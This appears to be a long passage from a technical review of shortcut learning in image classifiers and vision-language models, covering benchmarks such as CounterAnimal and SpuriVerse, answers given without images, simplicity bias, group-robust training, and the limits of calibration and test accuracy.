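To test CLIP on real photographs, Wang and colleagues collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the pictures and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. The test set, CounterAnimal, covers 45 animals in 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

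| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the pictures) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
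| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

ImageNet networks generally lost less accuracy than CLIP models. The fairest comparison is between the two ViT-B/16 models that both scored 85.0% on easy backgrounds. The CLIP model lost 4.4 points more than the ImageNet model.

However, the researchers chose CounterAnimal's pictures from a CLIP model's weak spots, which favours the ImageNet networks. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 100 combinations of animal and background, and never on the same ones. A test set built from one model's failures would give that model 0% and the other 100%, although both fail equally often. Spurious ImageNet comes from the errors of networks trained on ImageNet. On a set of spurious features that included 50 from Spurious ImageNet, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than ordinary linear classifiers.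 CLIP did worse on words with two meanings, such as "crane", and on pictures that contained writing.

CounterAnimal is still good evidence that CLIP models share weaknesses, because models trained on OpenAI's dataset lost 13 to 24 points even though they were not used to choose the pictures. It only weakly supports the claim that CLIP is generally less robust than ImageNet networks.

The background may not explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) removed the backgrounds and found that the gap of about 6 or 10 points hardly changed for some CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the lost accuracy to viewpoint, the animal's size and confusion between similar species.

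High ImageNet accuracy does not reliably indicate that a CLIP-type model will resist shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models on UrbanCars, artificial pictures in which both the scene and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can mislead the model about the type of car. They scored each model on the combination of car, scene and object it handled worst. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

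Sarridis and colleagues found almost no link between a model's size and its UrbanCars score (a correlation of 0.05), and a moderate link with the amount of training data (0.41). Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on CounterAnimal, where larger models lost less accuracy but more data alone did not help. Wang's study compared far fewer models and used natural photographs, so neither result is conclusive. Both studies found that carefully filtered training data helped.

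### SpuriVerse: patterns drawn from real errors

CounterAnimal covers only animals and backgrounds. To study a wider range of shortcuts, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain and suggested the feature. Two of the researchers reviewed these and kept 194. In a typical case, an umbrella might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is visibly shining.

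To test each suspected feature, the researchers then used an image generator to make ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 patterns for which at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the feature was present.

With only ten pictures in each group, some patterns could pass by chance. If a feature had no effect and a model got half of all the pictures right, the model would still show a gap of that size about 13% of the time. If three such models made unrelated errors, at least one would show such a gap about 35% of the time. Because 64% of the candidates passed, chance is unlikely to explain most of the passes, but it may explain some.

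The finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 1,364 questions. For each pattern, it includes the original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on it and on ordinary questions from the same sources. The table shows seven of those models.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
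| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original pictures. This was almost inevitable for GPT-4o, because the researchers selected questions it got wrong. The other 14 models' low scores are more informative, because they suggest that many models tend to choose the same wrong answers. But the gap between SpuriVerse and ordinary questions overstates the effect of spurious features, because many of the ordinary questions are easy.

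Not every pattern is a shortcut in the strict sense. About a third involve objects that tend to occur together, as when a model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for a skier. In the largest group, 37%, the most eye-catching thing in the picture misled the model, and a few patterns involve lookalikes, such as a mannequin mistaken for a person. A model could make these last two kinds of mistake without having learned any correlation.

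A simple change to the prompt prevented some of the errors. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and it lost only about 2 points on ordinary questions. Where the new prompt prevented an error, GPT-4o evidently had enough visual information to answer correctly.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect but also did more harm to the models' performance on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues trained two models on the generated pictures for most of the patterns and tested them on about 25 held-out patterns. Llama 3.2 11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original pictures, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 35.2% to 78.4%. On ordinary questions, Llama fell from 73.4% to 56.8% and Qwen from 81.2% to 67.2%. Mixing ordinary questions into the training set reduced these losses to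 about 9 and 7 points, but the models then reached only 71.2% and 64.8% on the held-out patterns.

The researchers suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features and looking at the whole scene. But every question in the training set had a tempting wrong answer, so the models may instead have simply learned to avoid the most obvious option. That would improve their results on new SpuriVerse patterns but worsen them on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right.

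The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, but newer models don't always resist shortcuts better. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) reports that newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL can score higher than older ones on general benchmarks and still be much more susceptible to spurious correlations when the context in a picture changes.

*Words Speak Louder?* (November 2026) tested models on 620 video clips in which the words suggest the wrong feeling, as in sarcasm or a polite refusal. The models had to decide whether the speaker's attitude was positive or negative. All the general-purpose models, which had no training for this task, scored far below chance. The clips were chosen because their words mislead, so any model that follows the words will score low, but these models could also have used the speaker's face and voice.

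### Answering without the picture

A model that relies on words may not need the picture to produce an answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call such answers mirages. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

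They then ran four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that scores 80% with the image could keep about 63% of its accuracy without it by guessing at random.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is a classic dataset shortcut, since the training and test questions share the same hidden patterns. The result shows that a model can do well on the benchmark using text alone, but it does not show that the vision-language models, which scored lower, used the same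 patterns.

To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This check can miss some of them, because GPT-5.1 usually did worse with that instruction than when it was given only the question. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a stricter check, in which a model is trained on the text of some test questions and then tested on the rest.

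Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining questions of MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, the three models scored 67% to 73% with the images, so the images clearly mattered. On the remaining questions of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, they scored only 15% to 23%, about the same as guessing. The filter is crude, however, because three models guessing at random among five options would remove about half of the questions even if every question required the image.

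Getting the same answer with and without a picture doesn't prove that a model ignored the picture, because the text and the image may each be enough to produce that answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison only as indirect evidence of what a model does when the image is present. Minimal pixel sets have the same limitation.

Replacing the picture with a wrong one is a harder test than removing it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models questions with a blank image, an unrelated image, or a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The models answered as if they had the right picture in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably too high, because human checks showed that the automatic judge overcounted such answers. In larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the rate fell from 45% at 7 billion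 parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training error than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

I(A; V | Q)

This is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, the difference is tiny, and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on questions paired with the right images, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 96%.

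Training the ten models to refuse to answer when the image was blank or wrong lowered the rate to between 3% and 18%. For the Qwen model, mirages nearly disappeared on blank images but still occurred for 24% of wrong images of the same kind. The model also refused to answer for 15% of right images, up from 3%.

### Misreading the picture

A model can also use the picture and misread it. Suppose a drawing shows a dog with five legs, and a model is asked how many legs it has. A model that answers "four" with or without the drawing is probably relying on prior knowledge about dogs. If it answers "six" only when it has the drawing, it has probably used the drawing and miscounted. The final score may not reveal a misreading. Kanade and Ganu (2026) point out in *Do You See Me* that models sometimes reach the right answer after misinterpreting an important part of the image.

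Current models are uneven at reading images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 21 visual abilities. Their accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and they all failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra had the best score outright in 11 abilities but trailed another model at judging colours. But models do better than people on some spatial tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about objects' relative positions, compared with 87.2% for people, although the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

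Models still occasionally get very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 text and image questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on every repeated try, the average for those five fell to 86%.

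Rare errors would explain much of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters for automating tasks, since a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. The error rates don't apply to everyday questions in general, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. Models have also improved markedly on the exam over the past six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

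Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This suggests trouble reading images, but it doesn't show that shortcuts caused the errors. A model that miscounts mugs may lack fine visual detail, lose track of which mugs it has counted, or rely on an association between hot drinks and steam. Testing for that last cause would require changing only the steam in the picture and checking whether the errors change.

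## Why does training favour shortcuts, and what reduces them?

Shortcuts appear in both old and new networks, whether they are trained on photographs or X-rays, with labels or captions. All these models learn by gradient descent, which changes a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in small steps that reduce its error on the training data. Relying on a prominent spurious feature is often the fastest way to reduce that error. Several remedies help, but the most reliable ones only work if someone has already identified the shortcut.

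### A worked example with two features

Suppose each picture shows a cow or a camel, and a model receives only two numbers describing it. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The true feature, the animal's shape, equals y. The spurious feature, the colour of the ground, equals 2y, because the ground fills more of the picture. The model multiplies shape by a weight w₁ and ground by a weight w₂, adds the results, and predicts "cow" if the total is positive.

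Multiplying the score by y gives the *margin*, which is positive when the prediction is right. For every picture in this training set, the margin is w₁ + 2w₂. Many pairs of weights make it equal to 1, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.2, 0.4), with a sum of 0.2. A model that uses shape alone needs the weights (1, 0), with a sum of 1. Each unit of weight on the ground adds twice as much to the margin as a unit on shape, because the ground number is twice as large.

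The smallest weights matter because most classifiers are trained to minimise an error measure called cross-entropy. For two classes, this error equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. If the model is linear and a straight boundary can separate the training data, the ratio between the weights approaches that of the smallest-weight solution, which here is 1 to 2.

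A cow on sand has a shape value of 1 and a ground value of −2. With the weights (0.2, 0.4), its score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model predicts "camel".

Now add some of these counterexamples to the training set. Their margin is w₁ − 2w₂, and it must also reach 1. The two conditions together require w₁ to be at least 1, so the smallest weights are now (1, 0) and the model ignores the ground. Even one counterexample changes the solution in this way, but gradient descent doesn't go straight there. If it starts from zero weights and a share q of the pictures are counterexamples, the first step changes w₁ and w₂ in the ratio

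1 : 2(1 − 2q)

With 5% counterexamples, the ratio is 1 to 1.8, so the ground's weight grows faster and the model gets every counterexample wrong. Later in training, the ordinary pictures have large margins and hardly affect the weight updates, so the misclassified counterexamples shift the weights back towards shape. If training stops before this happens, the model keeps the shortcut.

When the training data contain no counterexamples, they fit "cows are animals on grass" as well as "cows are animals of this shape". *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a general version of this problem, in which two causal explanations can produce identical training data but imply that different features will stay reliable. Every remedy therefore needs either extra information or an assumption about what shortcuts are like.

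### Memorising the counterexamples

Real images contain thousands of other numbers, which a network can use to fit the counterexamples without giving up the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear model trained on 1,000 artificial examples of 300 numbers each. One number always gave the right class. Another was ten times as large but agreed with the class only 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were random noise.

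The model classified every training example correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the spurious number agreed with the class, but only about 30% of the time when it didn't. It had learned the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the 100 or so exceptions. Memorising is easier when there are many noise values, because weights fitted to the exceptions' noise raise their margins in proportion to the number of values, but disturb the other examples only in proportion to the square root of that number.

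Puli and colleagues proved that the smallest-weight solution relies more on the spurious feature than on the true one when exceptions are rare, the spurious feature has large values and there is enough noise. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, and even though the true feature alone would classify every example correctly.

Their remedy is to change the error measure so that it starts rising again once an example's margin passes a set value. This pushes all examples towards the same margin. In the cow example, equal margins for cows on grass and cows on sand mean that w₁ + 2w₂ = w₁ − 2w₂, so w₂ must be zero. This argument holds only if the training data include at least one cow on sand.

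### Preferring the simpler feature

A feature's simplicity, as well as its size, can make training favour it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple rules. The paper defines a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using it.

In one experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, always a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four kinds of convolutional network reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the vehicles at random didn't change their accuracy, while replacing the digits at random reduced it to chance. The networks could have learned from the vehicles, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

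In that experiment, the digit was also a slightly better clue, so relying on it was reasonable. In a second experiment, the researchers made the simple feature the less accurate clue. Their artificial data had one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100%. Small networks relied entirely on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right, although they reached 100% when the simple feature was absent.

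This is strong evidence that simplicity bias can be extreme, but not that it is equally extreme in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". A photograph of a cow on grass doesn't have separate blocks for the cow and the grass that a researcher can shuffle.

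Simplicity also can't explain Puli and colleagues' result, because their true and spurious features were equally simple and differed only in size and reliability. Both explanations probably apply to real images, where a background can be larger than the object and easier to recognise.

### When richer images give worse results

A simple feature can keep a network from learning others, even when that feature is medically valid. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue, from 14 patients. One was an ordinary colour image of stained tissue. The other was an infrared image whose ten channels record how strongly the tissue absorbs different wavelengths, which reflects its chemistry. The researchers trained ResNet50 networks from scratch to tell whether a small square of tissue contained a tumour, and averaged the results over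 15 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets.

The networks trained on stained images reached 83.9% test accuracy, and those trained on infrared images reached 76.4%. Since 69% of the squares had no tumour, always answering "no tumour" would score about 69%.

Missing information doesn't explain the gap, because classifiers reached 83.2% when trained on imitation stained images that Oh and colleagues generated from the infrared ones with another network. Compressing the ten channels to three didn't help, so the number of channels doesn't explain it either.

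The researchers then averaged each infrared image into a single set of ten values, which removed all spatial detail, and trained new networks on the result. Test accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points, whereas averaging the stained images in the same way lowered it by more than 20 points. The infrared networks had evidently gained almost nothing useful from the shapes of cells and glands.

Oh and colleagues suggest that the average chemistry is enough to classify about 83% of the training images, so a network has little pressure to learn anything harder. In stained images colour is a weaker clue, so a network has to learn structure. This fits simplicity bias, although the chemistry is a real sign of disease and not a spurious feature. However, experts labelled the tissue from the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on them. Networks trained on infrared images also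 don't always fail to use structure. Oh and colleagues cite another prostate study, which labelled single pixels instead of whole squares and found that spatial context helped.

### Input dropout and ensembles

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies for overinterpretation. *Input dropout* sets each pixel to zero with a probability of 20%, in training and in use, so that a network can't depend on a few particular pixels. An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, here five ResNet18s. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the damaged images of CIFAR-10-C and the newer images of CIFAR-10.1.

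| Model | CIFAR-10 | Damaged images | Newer images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ResNet18 with input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet18s | 96.1% | 77.0% | 90.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 74.1% | 86.2% |
| VGG16 with input dropout | 91.1% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

Input dropout helped a lot with damaged images, perhaps because missing pixels resemble some of the damage, such as added noise. But it lowered accuracy more on the newer images than on the original test set. For ResNet18, the gap between the two test sets grew from 6.3 to 7.9 points, whereas one would expect it to shrink if input dropout had made the networks depend less on quirks of CIFAR-10.

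The ensemble did better than a single network on all three test sets, and its gap was slightly smaller, at 5.8 points. That makes it the safer choice, although it takes five times the computation.

Carter and colleagues' main evidence that ensembling and input dropout reduce overinterpretation is that both produced larger sufficient sets of pixels. People classify larger subsets more accurately, so the researchers infer that larger sets contain more meaningful content. There are good reasons to doubt this inference. Each network in an ensemble tends to respond to its own scattered pixels, and in the researchers' examples the ensemble's set draws on its members' sets. Five sets of about 26 pixels could total up to 130 pixels, or 13% of the image, and all of them could still be meaningless to a person. The four volunteers also never saw pixel sets from an ensemble or from a network with input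 dropout.

Set size can also grow without any change in the evidence a model uses. Recalibration enlarged ResNet18's average set, although it only rescales confidence and leaves every prediction the same. A larger set therefore means that a model needs more pixels to reach a given confidence, which is not enough to conclude that it uses better pixels.

Shah and colleagues also found that, on artificial data, ensembles and adversarially trained networks still ignored every complex feature. They suggest that ensembles become more accurate by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than learning harder ones such as shape.

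### Training for the worst-off group

If researchers know the shortcut, they can label it and train against it directly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) did this with Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. Bird type and background together make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

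Standard training minimises the average error over all images, so those 56 hardly count. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of L_g

Here L_g is the average error on group g. The method needs a group label, in this case the background, for every training image, but not for the images the model later classifies.

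A ResNet50 with standard training classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group DRO by itself raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which sex is a misleading clue to blond hair. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, so no group has much training error left to reduce, and the network may have memorised the rare images.

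Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training early, before the network could memorise the training data. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. With early stopping but no group DRO, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 6.7%. This matches the linear example, in which the model relies on the spurious feature early in training and on the true one only later.

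Retraining only the last layer of a network takes less computation than training the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this method in 2023 as deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the layer on data balanced across groups. It also needs group labels, but only for the images used to retrain the layer and choose the settings. In a comparison by Alavi, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 92.2%.

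Last-layer retraining can work only if the network has already learned the true feature but gives it too little weight. Alavi tested this condition with a version that uses edited images instead of group labels. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer on bird pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four strong artificial shortcuts in the pictures, retraining the last layer gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network. That network had barely learned what cats and dogs look like, so a new last layer had few useful features to draw on.

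### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one known shortcut, but real datasets have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). The background and the second object each match the car's type (city or country) in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy group DRO lost when one or both clues were misleading, compared with the usual mix of images.

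| Group labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling only one clue made the network much less sensitive to that clue but more than twice as sensitive to the other. Accuracy still improved on the hardest images, where both clues mislead.

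Alavi uses a simplified model, in which the clues add up, to show how removing a shortcut can either raise or lower the total evidence for the right answer. Suppose the car supplies 1.5 units of evidence for the right answer, and the background and another object supply 2 units each, for or against it. If only the object misleads, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, and the model is right. Removing the background's influence lowers the total to −0.5, making the model wrong, because the background had been cancelling out the object. If both clues mislead, removing the background's influence raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5, so the model is still wrong but closer to being right. In this simplified model, removing a shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, though it can lower that of others.

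Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that earlier researchers had missed. Many training images of cartons (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a box factory. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, although the watermark partly covered the boxes. CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points.

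The ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but the carton shortcut probably explains only part of this drop. The average probability of "carton" rose by less than 8 percentage points, so much of the drop may come from text covering the middle of the picture.

Trying to fix other shortcuts seemed to strengthen the watermark shortcut. After the researchers retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 36 points, compared with 30 after ordinary retraining. Retraining on images with altered backgrounds had the same effect. But the validation set has only 50 carton images, so the difference is only three images. The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is therefore much firmer for UrbanCars than for ImageNet.

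Li and colleagues reduced both UrbanCars shortcuts at once by training a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and combining the layers' predictions. Accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both shortcuts were misleading. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for each image, but someone must know which kinds of shortcut to edit. *MiMu* (2025), a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, leaves open how the shortcuts affect one another.

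### Remedies without group labels

Labelling groups takes a lot of work and is impossible for a shortcut nobody has noticed. One alternative, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a first model briefly, treats its mistakes as likely counterexamples, and gives those images more weight in training a second model. It assumes the first model has learned the shortcut and little else.

When a dataset has two shortcuts, the length of JTT's first training run determines which one it reduces. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found that a model given standard training relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data, and more on the co-occurring object after two. With a one-pass first model, JTT's accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the background was misleading and 13.3 points when the object was. With a two-pass first model, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

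Many methods of this kind also use group labels indirectly, to choose their settings. When Puli and colleagues removed those labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 75.2% to 53.3%, below the 57.5% of standard training. Their equal-margin methods reached 70% to 77% under the same conditions. Each figure is an average of only two training runs, but the differences are large.

More recent work tries to find the shortcut automatically. PEEL, one of the methods that Alavi tested, uses language models to compare images that a classifier gets wrong with those it gets right most easily, and to suggest what might be misleading it. The system then edits that feature in the training images, checks whether the classifier's scores change, and retrains the classifier on the edited images. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a dataset in which the location is a misleading cue.

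| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% |
| ShortcutProbe, no group labels | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| PEEL, AI-generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% |

PEEL with exact edits beat both methods that use group labels, but its edits came from a list of the benchmarks' own operations, such as swapping the background, and no such list would exist for ordinary photographs. With AI-generated edits, PEEL beat standard training on three of these datasets and failed on CelebA. The editing was the weak point, since only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed its automatic check changed the background type. ShortcutProbe did very well on three datasets and gained nothing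 on the fourth, so neither method is dependable without group labels.

Badly edited training images can also do harm. In an experiment on birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, Alavi trained a network on images with swapped backgrounds, and it reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%.

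Unlike the infrared tissue images, all these benchmarks contain shortcuts that researchers put there or already knew about. On the infrared images, the gains were small. Oh and colleagues tried more than a dozen general remedies that use no group labels, including JTT, random colour changes, ensembles and newer network designs. JTT did best, raising accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%, and most of the others added 2 or 3 points. The margins of error were 5 to 9 points, so the ranking of the remedies is unreliable, but none matched the 83.9% from stained images. Combining the infrared images with imitation stained ones reached 84.7%, though that remedy relied on knowing which kind of image would make a network learn structure.

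Other repairs also need human knowledge. SpuFix depends on people to label spurious components, and fine-tuning on SpuriVerse depends on a collection of known errors.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones, and that the usual tests show whether a model avoids a known shortcut but not whether it uses the right features instead. Results for the same method can also differ widely. On UrbanCars, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 86.9% in Alavi's comparison. When Li and colleagues ran it with labels for both shortcuts, accuracy was about 45% on images where both shortcuts were misleading. The two studies may have retrained the last layer on different images, and both shortcuts are misleading in only 0.25% of the UrbanCars training set.

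## When does a confident prediction deserve trust?

No remedy guarantees a model without shortcuts, so people still have to judge how far to trust a model's predictions, usually from its test accuracy, its confidence and perhaps a heatmap. Accuracy and calibration measure how often a model is right on images like those in the test set, but not why it is right. Explanation methods such as heatmaps often miss a shortcut that nobody suspects.

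### A calibrated model that reads only a marker

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 X-rays, half from patients with a disease and half from healthy people. Staff have put a marker on 90% of the diseased images and 10% of the healthy ones. A model that uses only the marker predicts "diseased" with 0.9 confidence when the marker is present and "healthy" with 0.9 confidence when it is absent. It gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, so its accuracy matches its confidence and it is perfectly calibrated.

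Now a clinic that marks every image starts using the model. Only 5% of its patients have the disease. The model still predicts "diseased" with a confidence of 0.9 for every patient, but it is right only 5% of the time, so 950 out of 1,000 patients get a false alarm.

The lower disease rate explains only part of this failure. If the clinic had marked images as the hospital did, the share of marked images that came from ill patients would be

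(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

Marking every image removes the remaining information and lowers the share to 5%.

Recalibrating the model on more images from the hospital would change nothing. Similarly, Carter and colleagues' calibration check can't rule out this kind of error because it used test pictures from the benchmark itself. Recalibrating on the clinic's own images would bring the predicted risk down to 5% for every patient. The model would be calibrated again, but its predictions couldn't be used to tell who is ill.

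### Equal scores, different models

If nothing else in the hospital's images predicts the disease as well as the marker does, any model with the best possible test score has to use the marker. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, *underspecification*, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but work differently. A model that avoids the shortcut may then be among the best on the test, but developers can't identify it from its score. Which model they get can depend on the random numbers used to start training.

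D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

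Pairs of these networks gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet test images and 51% of images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase is expected because the networks got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and two wrong answers can differ. Copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million images, disagreed less often, on 6% of ImageNet and 25% of ObjectNet.

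Calibration can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. They show two copies with nearly identical calibration on all four types but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The fifth type had only 287 images, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But checking calibration on the four familiar types would not have distinguished the two copies.

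### When better test scores carry over

Despite these results, there is strong evidence that a test score can be informative about performance elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data across more than 3,000 models. After they rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost on a straight line. The table gives R², which is 1 when every model lies exactly on the line.

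| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, newer pictures gathered in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also gathered in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, after training on ImageNet | New locations | 66 | 0.881 |
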